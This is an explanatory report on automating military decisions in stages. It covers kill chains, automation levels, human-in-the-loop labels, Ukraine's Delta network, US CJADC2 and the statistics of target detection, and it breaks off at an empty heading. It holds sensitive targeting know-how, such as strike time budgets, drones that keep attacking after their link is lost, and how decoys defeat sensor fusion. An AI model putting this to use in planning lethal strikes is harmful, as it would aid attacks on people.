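# Automating military decisions in stages: from networked sensors to AI decisions, and where humans stay in control

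## What does it mean to automate a military decision in stages?

Military decision automation is the use of machines to do some or all of the work between detecting something on a battlefield and acting on it. That work includes collecting readings from radars, cameras and satellites, interpreting them, choosing a response and carrying it out. Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades but have seldom automated all of it at once. For example, a warship's computer may track every aircraft within range while an officer decides which to fire at. A description of such an arrangement has to state which part of the work the machine does and how much of that part it does without a person. Engineers and psychologists developed terms for both between 1978 and 2000, and military writers have used them since, though with some criticism.

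One example is a strike on a mobile missile launcher, a heavy truck that hides in a wood, drives out to a clearing, fires and leaves. An attacker has to find it, make sure it is a launcher and not a timber lorry, and hit it before it drives off.

### The kill chain and the decision loop

The US military divides an attack on a target such as a mobile launcher into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which soldiers call the kill chain. In the find step, a sensor picks up something that might be a target, say a large vehicle on a forest road in a satellite radar image. To fix it, operators point more sensors at the vehicle, confirm that it is a launcher, establish its exact position, and estimate how long it will stay there. They then track it until the attack is over. If they lose it under the trees, they probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again. People make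 the choices in the target step. Staff check that the launcher is a lawful target and that attacking it serves the commander's aims, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon, and obtain approval. In the engage step, the order goes out and the weapon strikes. Analysts then assess the damage, and the commander may order a second attack.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for one real chain, from sighting to strike. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2.48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater at the spot. Roughly 48 of the 60 minutes passed before commanders re-routed the bomber, so a faster aircraft would have saved very little time. The first places to look for a shorter chain are therefore reporting, checking and approving. But American soldiers captured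 Hussein alive that December, and running the later steps faster could not have corrected a sighting that was wrong or out of date.

In the 1970s, John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, gave a more general description of fighting, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the result and repeats the cycle. To orient is to make sense of an observation using what one already knows. Military writers call this the OODA loop. The launcher's crew also goes through this loop. If the crew needs ten minutes to notice a drone and drive away, and the attacker needs twenty to get from sighting to impact, the missile lands on an empty road. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, counts the loop among the models that armed forces developed to gain an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster. It also identifies a resulting tension between the speed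 that AI offers and the need for human control inside the cycle.

### Four stages of work

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) tried to set out what a machine should do, which neither the kill chain nor the loop was meant to do. They wrote for designers of automated systems in general, and sorted the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These classes can fairly be called stages because each normally feeds the next. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can be automated to a different degree in each.

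| Stage | In the launcher strike | OODA loop | Kill chain, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Satellites and drones image the forest road | Observe | Find, fix, track, assess |
| Analysing it | An analyst or a program works out that the vehicle is a launcher and where it is heading | Orient | Find, fix, track, assess |
| Choosing an action | An officer or a program selects the weapon, the aircraft and the moment | Decide | Target |
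| Carrying it out | The missile flies to the launcher and explodes | Act | Engage |

The last column is only approximate because the four stages are kinds of work, and most moments in an attack's kill chain involve more than one kind. In the find step alone, machines may gather data, assess it, flag people or objects as hostile, or do some mixture of these (Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

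Most of the technology that armed forces now buy under the heading of AI and networks fits this scheme. Networked sensors belong to the first stage, though the network also carries results from each stage to the next. Data analytics belongs to the second stage, including object recognition in images and sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. AI decision functions belong to the third. Some are decision-support systems, which rank or recommend options and leave the formal decision to a person, and others make the selection themselves. Autopilots and homing missiles belong to the fourth. AI techniques can be used at any stage, so readers learn almost nothing from the statement that a force "has adopted AI" unless they know which stage it refers to. A program that sharpens a blurred radar image may use similar mathematics to one that picks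 the target, but the consequences of an error are very different.

Lundgren and Wood would object to saying that a machine makes decisions. On their account, machines only execute processes, and only people make decisions in the moral or legal sense. The engineering sense is less demanding, since a machine decides whenever its output determines what happens next. A reader can accept their point about responsibility and still need the engineering sense, because people must be able to ask whether an officer or a ranking program chose one launcher over another twenty kilometres away.

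Software can carry out all four stages of a cyber operation, in which one side breaks into or disables another side's computers. A program scans a network, works out which machines run a version of some software with a known flaw, picks a way in and uses it. O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain®*, from a textbook on cyberwarfare, starts from the same six military steps as the launcher strike. In the launcher strike, however, a drone unit, an intelligence cell, a headquarters and a bomber crew pass results to one another, and a person has a chance to look at each result as it arrives. In the cyber operation, each stage produces data that the next program can already read, so the process need not stop for a person unless a designer builds in a stop.

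### Ten levels, and who has to say yes

The usual scale for the degree of automation is older than the four stages. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. An operator on the surface might guide a manipulator arm through every movement, or might give the computer a short task and supervise. The scale's ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. The table paraphrases the levels in the wording that became standard after 2000.

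| Level | What the computer does | With the launcher in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | An officer works from a map and a telephone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every weapon within range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one aircraft with one weapon |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer presses "approve" and the order goes out |
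| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after sixty seconds unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer learns that a missile is on its way |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The officer has to enquire |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | The officer may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The officer has no part |

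Some steps change the officer's role more than others. Moving from level 3 to level 4 leaves the officer with two fewer options to compare. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that a strike goes ahead if the officer is on another call and doesn't respond, whereas at level 5 it would not.

The scale also fits the deciding and acting stages better than the sensing and analysis stages. Offering options and waiting for approval are ways of choosing an action, and the later levels describe carrying it out, so they do not obviously apply to a radar. Parasuraman and colleagues claimed only that automation ranges from low to high at all four stages, and "low", "moderate" and "high" are about as exact as anyone can be about the sensing and analysis of the launcher. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, adapts the 2000 model for security work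 and applies its own five levels only to the deciding and acting stages.

In military and political debate, three coarser labels are more common. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the individual action. Level 5 has a human in the loop, and level 6 has a human on the loop. At level 7, the label depends on the weapon. If the missile has a data link and an abort command, the officer who learns of the launch can still stop the strike and is on the loop. Without the link, the officer is out of the loop.

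Not all writers apply the labels this way. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, attaches a loop label to each of eight levels taken from NASA, the US space agency. It was written with fleets of uncrewed naval boats in mind. At level 4, which the paper labels "in the loop", the automation proposes tasks and a person picks one, but if the person doesn't choose within a set time, the system carries out its own proposal. Under the stricter definition, that is a human on the loop. A navy that had promised its parliament a human in the loop could therefore field these boats and believe it had kept its promise.

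Even when everyone agrees on its definition, the label "human in the loop" leaves out a lot. Two systems for striking the launcher could both have a human in the loop because each needs a person's approval before it releases a weapon.

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the network steers satellites and drones | High: the network steers satellites and drones |
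| Analysing it | Moderate: software marks large vehicles, and an analyst judges which is a launcher | High: software identifies the launcher and estimates how many civilians are near it |
| Choosing an action | Level 3: the officer compares three options and may reject them all | Level 5: the officer approves or refuses one proposal |
| Carrying it out | Low: a crew flies to the area, looks again and releases the weapon | High: the missile navigates and homes in by itself |

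The people in system A decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, whether it is worth a strike, which weapon suits the place and, at the last moment, whether the scene still matches the briefing. In system B, software frames a question and one person answers yes or no. If the software has mistaken a timber lorry for a launcher, the officer in B can catch the error only by checking the images behind the proposal, which takes time and access that the system may not provide. The handover point, where a decision passes between machine and human, comes early in A and again at each later stage, but only once in B, late in the process.

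*Builder, Defender, Breaker* defines the human roles as well as the levels. An operator approves each action, while a supervisor sets the limits in advance and watches the machine work within them. The paper requires that an operator be competent in the task and have specified information and enough time to make the decision. A person can be described as "in the loop" without any of these conditions being met.

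A more radical complaint is about the metaphor of a person "in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to control engineering, specifically to an early drawing by Sheridan and co-workers in which a sensor feeds a controller and the controller drives an actuator. An extension of the circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the system, and that person is literally in a loop. The paper argues that software that produces decisions has no comparable circuit, so the phrase suggests a control that may not exist. The complaint is weaker for the end of the launcher strike, where a missile, its seeker and an abort button do form a circuit. It applies well to the analysing and choosing stages, where the person often receives a result and cannot control the process that produced it. *Humanwashing* also draws from 1995 work by Endsley and Kiris a distinction between a control loop and an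 information loop. An officer who watches the launcher on a screen and cannot halt the missile is in the information loop only.

### Other staged schemes

In *Losing the Loop*, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026), researchers at the US National Defense University, propose a single scale for the whole human-machine team, with five levels of rising autonomy. Assistive AI gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations. Advisory AI ranks options and shapes courses of action. Under supervisory autonomy, the system executes limited tasks while a person oversees it. Under conditional autonomy, it selects and executes within a defined set of missions. At the highest level, it directs itself across complex environments. For each level, they describe the human role, the effect on the person's thinking, the main risk and the kind of engagement required. At the advisory level, for example,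 the ranking begins to frame the officer's view before deliberation starts, and their remedy is to question the model's assumptions.

The essay's central claim is that as autonomy rises, human judgment moves from the moment of action to system design, authorisation and policy. It adds that risk grows when human engagement weakens, and that more autonomy does not by itself increase it. Both claims are plausible, and system B shows how the first could come about, but the essay offers no measurements for either. It also gives no example to support its statement that AI in intelligence and surveillance work has already narrowed what people consider before they review anything. The essay presents its authors' own views, not the university's.

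Unlike the four stages, the ladder describes a whole system with a single level, which can hide differences between its parts. System B steers its sensors with hardly any human help, which looks like conditional autonomy, but its strike requires a signature, which looks like the advisory level. Annett and Giordano do treat the level as adjustable, with deeper human involvement for riskier missions and compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. But this varies the level between missions, and describing the launcher strike requires different levels within one mission.

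The Chinese military uses a different kind of scheme, which covers how an entire force equips itself. Its planners describe modernisation as mechanisation (engines, armour and aircraft), then informatisation (networks and data), then "intelligentisation" (AI). Informatisation corresponds roughly to automating the acquisition of information and part of its analysis, and intelligentisation to automating more of the analysis and some of the choosing. Mechanisation has almost no counterpart among the four stages, apart from the engine that carries the weapon. Official guidance since 2020 has called for developing all three parts of the scheme together, so their sequence is a poor guide to the order in which any particular decision passes to machines.

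### Objections to stages and levels

Automating one stage of a decision can change how people do the rest, which is easy to miss when the work is divided into stages. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) criticizes the 2000 model for treating the human largely as whatever remains after the machine has taken its share. Complacency and fading skill then appear as side effects of a design choice, when they are part of how the joint system works. In the launcher strike, an analyst who has seen the software identify two hundred vehicles correctly will look at the next one differently, even though the analyst's formal task has not changed. Parasuraman and colleagues recognized that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, and they made the effects on human performance their main criterion for judging a design, ahead of reliability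 and the consequences of errors. Still, their scheme lets a designer specify what the machine does but offers no comparable way to specify how machine and person depend on each other.

The same paper cites Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who argues for systems that are both highly automated and highly controllable. He rejects the assumption, also implied by a ladder, that more automation means less human control. An invented example shows how both can increase. Suppose that the launcher will stay in its clearing for 20 minutes, that people need 11 minutes to find and identify it, and that the weapon needs 5 minutes to arrive. The officer has 20 − 11 − 5 = 4 minutes to choose. If software cuts the finding and identifying to 3 minutes, the officer has 12. More automation in the early stages has tripled the time for human judgment in the third. The commander decides whether the officer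 gets to use the extra time, and could instead divide the 12 minutes among three launchers, at 4 minutes each.

An empirical doubt is harder to answer. In their reply to a critical commentary by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They report a frustrating gap between what the models predict and what people observe in real operations, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of working designers. If they are right, how often system B's officer will catch a mistaken lorry can't be worked out from the system's table, and researchers would have to observe officers at work to find out.

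The usual reply to the complaint about ladders is that levels can differ by stage, which the 2000 model allowed from the start. Lundgren and Wood's definitions include both the level of autonomy and the functions it applies to. They give a good reason for naming the function. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. A count of automated tasks could be the same in both cases.

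Van Tuijn and colleagues built two interfaces to test the idea with experts in naval operations. In one, the automation proposed tasks and a person chose among them (their level 4). In the other, the automation generated and executed tasks towards goals that a person had set (their level 6). Two experts went through a scenario that rose in three steps from low urgency to an acute threat, and they did not clearly prefer either interface. The team then designed a mixed version. It gathers and interprets information at level 6, but the operator can still see the unfiltered data. It proposes ranked actions at level 4, carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, and waits for approval before doing anything dangerous or escalatory. Two more experts assessed this version, and the evaluations supported using different levels for different steps of the OODA loop.

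Four experts' judgments of interface designs are thin evidence, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The designers acknowledge that operators may lose track of who is in control, and that heavily automating the early steps can lead to over-reliance or late intervention afterwards. The second drawback is the same as the interdependence objection. Assigning a level of automation to each stage describes a system such as B more accurately than a single label does, and it shows a designer where to put the handover points, but it does not predict what the person at a handover point will do.

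The stages follow a logical order, since somebody or something has to detect the launcher before anyone can choose to strike it, but armed forces did not automate them in that order. Under a broad definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Lundgren and Wood count landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar emissions among the systems that have fitted this definition for decades. A landmine senses a target and explodes with no network and almost no analysis. Armies were already laying mines in large numbers when sightings still reached headquarters by field telephone.

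## How does a connected battlefield work, and what does it already automate?

A connected battlefield replaces the field telephone with a data network. A sighting by one unit's sensor becomes a digital record that every unit with permission can use, without anyone reading coordinates over a radio. Machines now collect and pass on much of the data, which is part of the first stage of the work, and do a growing share of the initial analysis, which is part of the second. In Ukraine's system and in the American tests, people generally still confirm what an object is and decide whether to attack it.

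### One detection, step by step

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine, describes the process in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. He watched operators use Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software. A drone films a road, and software searches the video for vehicles. That software may run on the drone, in the pilot's control station or on a distant server, where a program called Avengers inspects video from many crews at once.

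Where the software runs determines what the radio link has to carry. Suppose jamming has cut a link to 100 kilobits a second. Ten seconds of video at 5 megabits a second is 50 megabits, which would take more than eight minutes to send. A record of about 400 kilobits, containing the coordinates, the time and one small picture, would take four seconds. A drone that processes its own images can therefore report over a link too slow for its video, but the person at the other end sees only the picture the software sent.

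In Delta, a person then reviews the alert, classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows (perhaps "howitzer" or just "car"), and publishes it to a layer of the shared map.

The next step is to work out whether the vehicle, say a truck, is already on that map. Suppose it drives at 10 metres a second and another drone reported a truck one minute earlier. If that report lies 500 metres away, the two could be the same vehicle, since it could have covered 600 metres in that minute. If it lies 900 metres away, there are probably two trucks. A wrong match removes a real truck from the map, and a missed match adds one that does not exist. A correct match allows sensor fusion, which combines the reports into a more accurate one. If two drones locate a parked truck independently, with typical errors of 30 and 40 metres, the best weighted average of their two estimates has an error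 of 1/√(1/30² + 1/40²) = 24 metres.

A series of matched positions forms a track. Delta stores it with the images, times, earlier sightings and the name of the person or crew who reported the object, so a strike crew can ask them whether the truck is still moving. Users can also set alerts for a zone or a type of object, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone crew within range sees the truck appear and checks whether it has a suitable weapon, while the first crew keeps watching and an analyst refines the identification. The local commander may already have delegated the authority to fire.

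Several small decisions along the way are automated, and nobody reviews them individually. Detection software, for example, produces no alert for anything that scores below a set threshold. According to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*, Ukraine's defence minister claimed in October 2025 that automatic detection finds 70 per cent of individual pieces of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average, and that detection at night was still in development. If so, three in ten pieces produce no alert and reach the map only if a person notices them. The 70 per cent figure also means little without the false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold raises both.

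Software can also choose where sensors look next. A radar that picks up a moving object can direct a camera to the same spot, which engineers call cueing. Convery (2025) wrote in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* that parts of this were already automatic. A camera that turns towards one road stops watching another, so an automatic cue also determines what goes unwatched. Andreasen's operator still made that choice personally, picking 30 live feeds from a much larger pool.

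### From network-centric warfare to joint all-domain command and control

American officers developed the idea behind the connected battlefield in the 1990s and called it network-centric warfare. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) describes it as a shift of focus from the individual ship, tank or aircraft to the network that joins them. A gun crew on the network can fire at a target that only a distant radar has found. The paper also warns that a general who sees the same picture as a squad will be tempted to command the squad directly. A shared picture also allows commanders to delegate, and on Andreasen's account, Ukrainian commanders have mostly let the lowest level that can act do so.

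The present US version is joint all-domain command and control, where the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and added "combined" to the name in 2023 to include allies, making the abbreviation CJADC2. It is a concept that guides many purchases rather than a single system. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the "swivel chair" method that CJADC2 is meant to replace, in which an analyst reads data on several displays and types it into another system. The first slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic and unhelpful.

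Progress is hard to measure. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reported that the Pentagon announced this version in February 2024. Fourteen months later, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress and that several regional commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The gains that GAO lists were reported by the users themselves. US Central Command said that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting tools from one series of experiments. An Army corps processed 55 targets a day in a real operation, and its officials believed that AI could raise this to 5,000.

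In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of CJADC2, the Pentagon's connected-battlefield concept, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that his memo relies on Maven, a Palantir mapping and targeting system that every regional command already uses.

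The Army's part is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, which has four layers. Radios and satellites move the data, computers store it, a shared data layer converts it to a common format, and applications display it. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) describes a ten-day trial in the Californian desert in July, with about 10,000 participants and a dedicated opposing force. The general whose division used the system called it "functional but not optimized". *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by September the Army had begun giving a baseline version to III Armored Corps, the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under a new fielding process.

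The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found no detailed schedule and no estimate of the lifetime cost, though the Army had already identified about $3.3 billion in costs up to fiscal 2026. It also cites an Army evaluation of a test early in the year. The evaluation judged the communications resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity", and left trials of the data layer over simulated bad links to later events. The division's general said that the July trial stressed the whole system, but this statement does not show how much data got through.

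### Delta

Ukraine began with much less. In 2014 a group of volunteers, Aerorozvidka, flew reconnaissance drones for the artillery and found that targets had often gone by the time their location reached the guns through a chain of radio calls, so they created a shared digital map. The defence ministry took it over in 2023. Janes reported that in August 2025 the defence minister announced a decree to introduce the map at all levels and make it the only channel for data exchange.

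Delta connects fewer systems than Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, claimed in May 2026, when he told the Senate that it joins every drone, sensor and shooter in one network and that American systems do not (Military Times, *Ukraine’s battlefield integration surpasses US military’s, Army secretary says*, 2026). Andreasen notes that some drones show detections to their own pilot without connecting to Delta at all. CSIS, using 2024 figures, found that Kropyva, a popular artillery program, shared data with Delta but was not fully integrated.

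DELTA still operates on a large scale. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 75,000 video streams a day and more than 8 million new map objects a month. Troops logged 200,218 drone strikes in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. The same programme rewards units for the strikes they record, so part of the rise may come from more diligent recording. CSIS gives a goal of 100,000 users but no actual count.

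Even on a connected battlefield, much of the work is manual. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports from an underground command post where software drew a red frame around a running Russian soldier. A duty officer then entered the coordinates. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes, and the first one missed.

Claims about speed vary because they time different things. In Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, a deputy defence minister said that passing on the data for a strike could take up to 72 hours before Delta. According to the same article, as reposted by JL (2025), Ukrainian forces now frequently spot and hit a target within two minutes. The 72 hours is a worst case that excludes the strike itself, while the two minutes is a good case that includes it, so the two figures don't show how many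 times faster the process has become. A more useful comparison is the time from a unit's report to the first artillery rounds, which a battalion chief of staff interviewed by Méheut and Konovalova said had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate, but both figures are for the same steps.

### A time budget for one truck

Suppose a truck is driving along a straight road at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), within range of an artillery battery. The delays in this time budget are invented, except for the two seconds for automatic detection, which come from the Ukrainian claim. The delays from report to firing add up to 20 minutes with hand-offs and about three minutes over the network, in line with the battalion officer's figures.

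| Step | By hand-offs | By network | Truck's travel, by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or a program notices the truck in the video | 30 s | 2 s | 20 m |
| A person checks and classifies it | 30 s | 30 s | 300 m |
| The report reaches a battery that can fire | 1,020 s | 6 s | 60 m |
| A commander decides | 60 s | 60 s | 600 m |
| The crew aims and fires | 120 s | 120 s | 1,200 m |
| The shell flies | 40 s | 40 s | 400 m |
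| Total | 1,300 s | 258 s | 2,580 m |

With hand-offs, the truck travels 13 kilometres before the shell lands. The network saves 1,042 seconds, nearly all of them in passing on the report. In the US Army, according to Andreasen, that time goes to a series of manual steps. A drone crew reports by voice or chat and sends a screenshot, staff enter the target in one system and develop it in another, and somebody types it into the artillery's computer. But part of Ukraine's saving comes from delegation, because a report that doesn't have to go up to a headquarters arrives sooner on any equipment. Neither Andreasen's account nor the battalion officer's figures separate the time saved by delegation from the time saved by the network.

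Of the remaining 258 seconds, people account for 210, the shell's flight for 40 and the machines for 8. A perfect network would gain another 80 metres of road. Removing the check and the commander's decision would gain 900, so pressure for more speed soon becomes pressure to shorten or remove the human steps. In one engagement in a US Army test in 2020, according to Convery, AI and automation cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, with a person still approving the shot. Osborn (2026) writes of milliseconds in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, but that can describe only the machine steps.

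Total time matters because the truck may reach cover in a wood, but the age of its last known position matters more for accuracy. A shell aimed at where the truck was first seen lands 2,580 metres behind it. If a drone keeps the truck in view and the battery receives its position at the moment of firing, the truck has only the next 40 seconds, in which it travels 400 metres, to depart from its predicted path. A weapon that can steer in flight can correct for that too, if it receives the new position.

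### How the network fails

An enemy can jam radio links or cut cables, and Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) warns that links which work perfectly in training may fail completely when this happens. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, which protects the servers from Russian missiles but makes front-line units depend on an internet connection, often through Starlink satellites. Andreasen wants devices to store a local copy of the map and synchronise it later. After five minutes without an update, though, the truck could be 3 kilometres from where the map shows it.

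Too much data can do similar harm. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the US Army's networks, said in June 2026 that the force is saturated with sensors and has "a data management problem", according to MeriTalk's *Defense Leaders Key on Data Dominance, Faster Tech Fielding*. When a link is full, a person or software has to decide which reports wait.

A decoy does more harm on a good network than on a bad one, because every unit receives the false target at once. CSIS says Avengers can tell decoys from real equipment but gives no error rate, and Andreasen lists decoys, duplicate reports and compromised accounts among the failures that units should train for. Duplicate reports can make a fused position look more accurate than it is, so people trust it more than they should. If one report with a 30-metre error arrives twice by different routes and software treats the copies as independent,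 it will calculate an error of 30/√2, or about 21 metres, when the actual error is still 30.

Even when the radio link works, systems may be unable to read one another's data. Driscoll blames a budget process that rewarded companies for guarding their intellectual property, and in 2026 he brought contractors to a base in Colorado to remove the barriers between their products. Gateways can translate between formats, but they can't supply what the sender left out, such as the time of a sighting. Secrecy rules also block data. GAO calls excessive classification a significant hindrance, and Andreasen observes that putting a target on a classified network can keep it from the drone crew that needs it.

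### Why a lost link leads to autonomy

Jamming the link to a commander's map leaves the commander with old information. It is a harder problem when the link controls a weapon in flight, because the designer has to decide in advance what the weapon will do if no one can reach it. The weapon can turn back, land or destroy itself, or it can continue with the information it already has.

If drones stop attacking when they lose the link to their pilot, the enemy can defend itself by jamming that link. Suppose that a pilot hits with 80 per cent of attacks while the link holds, that the drone alone would hit with 50 per cent, and that the link holds in 60 attacks out of 100. Drones that stop when they lose the link make 0.8 × 60 = 48 hits. Drones that continue make another 0.5 × 40 = 20, for a total of 68. If stronger jamming leaves only 20 links intact, drones that stop make 16 hits and drones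 that continue make 56. These numbers are invented, but there is some support for the pilot's advantage. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often steer the final approach by hand because they hit more often than the automatic tracking does. In this example, the case for autonomy depends on jamming and grows stronger as jamming increases, even if the software never improves.

Letting drones continue after they lose the link reduces human control. In the first case 40 attacks out of 100 can no longer be called off, and in the second 80. An enemy can jam the supervising officer's abort command in the middle of an attack, and if a bus then pulls up beside the truck, nobody can stop the drone. How much this matters depends on what "continue" means. A drone that keeps its aim on a truck that a person selected, as some already do, still carries out a human choice, although on old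 information, but one that goes looking for another truck does not.

A force can also try to keep the link working. Defense One (2025) describes a return to fixed lines, especially fibre optics, because they are harder to disrupt than radio. Radio jamming does not affect a drone controlled through a fibre that it trails behind it, and the pilot can call off the attack up to the last moment, but the drone can fly only as far as the fibre reaches.

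## What does the machine decide when it analyses battlefield data?

Even when a link survives jamming, people or software must still interpret the images, radar echoes and intercepted signals it delivers. When software does this, it decides, in the engineering sense, which patches of an image are objects, what to call them, whether two reports describe the same thing, and which results a person sees first. People have already shaped these results by labelling the examples the software learned from, setting its thresholds, and keeping, or failing to keep, the records it uses. An officer who reads the finished list cannot see those choices.

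### From pixels to a proposed target

Suppose a program receives satellite photographs of the forest where the missile launcher is hidden. The first step is detection. A neural network, which is a program that has adjusted millions of internal numbers by working through examples, gives each patch of the photograph a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the vehicles in those examples. It draws a box around any patch that scores above a threshold, such as 0.6, and discards the rest. People made the examples by drawing boxes on older photographs and labelling them. If those photographs showed only deserts, the network may give a launcher under snowy branches a score of 0.3 and discard it.

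When engineers test the program, they must also decide what counts as finding a vehicle. The usual rule compares the box the program drew around the vehicle with the box a person drew. It divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and a result of 0.5 or more counts as a match. Two boxes of 10 by 10 metres, one shifted 5 metres sideways, share 50 square metres and cover 150, which gives 0.33. The test therefore records a miss and a false alarm, although an officer looking at the screen would say the program had found the vehicle. A looser rule would raise the same program's published accuracy.

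Classification names the object. The program gives each name on its list a score, and the scores add up to 1, for example 0.90 for "launcher", 0.08 for "timber lorry" and 0.02 for "fuel tanker". If the list has no entry for mobile cranes, the program still gives a crane one of those three names, sometimes with a high score.

The score is also easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose that half the training pictures showed launchers, and that in that mixture a score of 0.90 meant a 90 per cent chance of a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1. In a region where one large vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence multiplies them by 9, giving odds of 1 to 11, so the chance that this vehicle is a launcher is about 8 per cent.

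Sensor fusion then joins the photograph to other reports, such as a radar track or an intercepted radio call, using a matching rule that an engineer set in advance. Fusion also joins new readings to old records. If a database lists a compound as a naval barracks, software may apply that label to every building inside the old boundary. Somebody has to decide how old a record can get before the program warns its user or stops relying on it.

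Scoring turns these estimates into a number for how much a target is worth attacking. In a made-up example, the score is 100 times the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, minus a weight *w* times the number of civilians likely to die. Vehicle A has a 0.9 probability of being a launcher and is near a house where six civilians live, all of whom would probably die in an attack. Vehicle B has a probability of 0.7 and has no civilians nearby. A scores 90 − 6*w* and B scores 70, so A ranks first if *w* is below about 3.3. Whoever set *w* therefore decided which vehicle ranks first, possibly months before either appeared.

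To rank targets, the machine sorts them by score and shows the top of the list. If staff ask for 50 targets, they don't see number 51, so they can't object to its omission.

### Why most alarms can be false

When targets are rare among many similar objects, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its test results are excellent. Suppose a region has 10,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The detector flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It finds 95 launchers, misses 5, and flags 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 other vehicles. Of its 293 alarms, 95 are right, or about 32 per cent. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes one person about 24 hours.

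A second sensor, such as a radar that responds to metal and shape, then examines the 293 flagged vehicles. It confirms 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms an average of 85.5 launchers and 9.9 other vehicles, so about 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. But the two sensors together miss an average of 14.5 launchers, compared with 5 for the first sensor alone.

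The 90 per cent figure depends on the camera and the radar making independent errors. Suppose that half of the 198 false alarms are lorries carrying long steel pipes, which look like missile tubes on both sensors, and that the radar confirms 80 per cent of these lorries. It then wrongly confirms 79 pipe lorries and about 5 of the other vehicles.

| Which alarms remain | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are right |
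|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 85.5 | 9.9 | 90% |
| Both sensors, half the false alarms alike to both | 85.5 | 84 | 50% |

A routine test of the radar would hardly reveal the problem, because the 99 pipe lorries are so few among 9,900 vehicles that they raise its overall false-alarm rate only from 5 per cent to just under 6. Software that assumes the errors are independent will still display 90 per cent confidence when the true probability is about 50 per cent. An enemy can cause the same error deliberately with a decoy that has the right shape and radar echo. Two programs that use the same out-of-date record are worse still, because the second only repeats the first's report.

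The share of alarms that are correct also falls as an air force destroys its targets. Once it has destroyed 80 of the 100 launchers, the unchanged detector finds 19 of the 20 that remain and still flags the same 198 other vehicles, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct.

### Lavender and the Gospel

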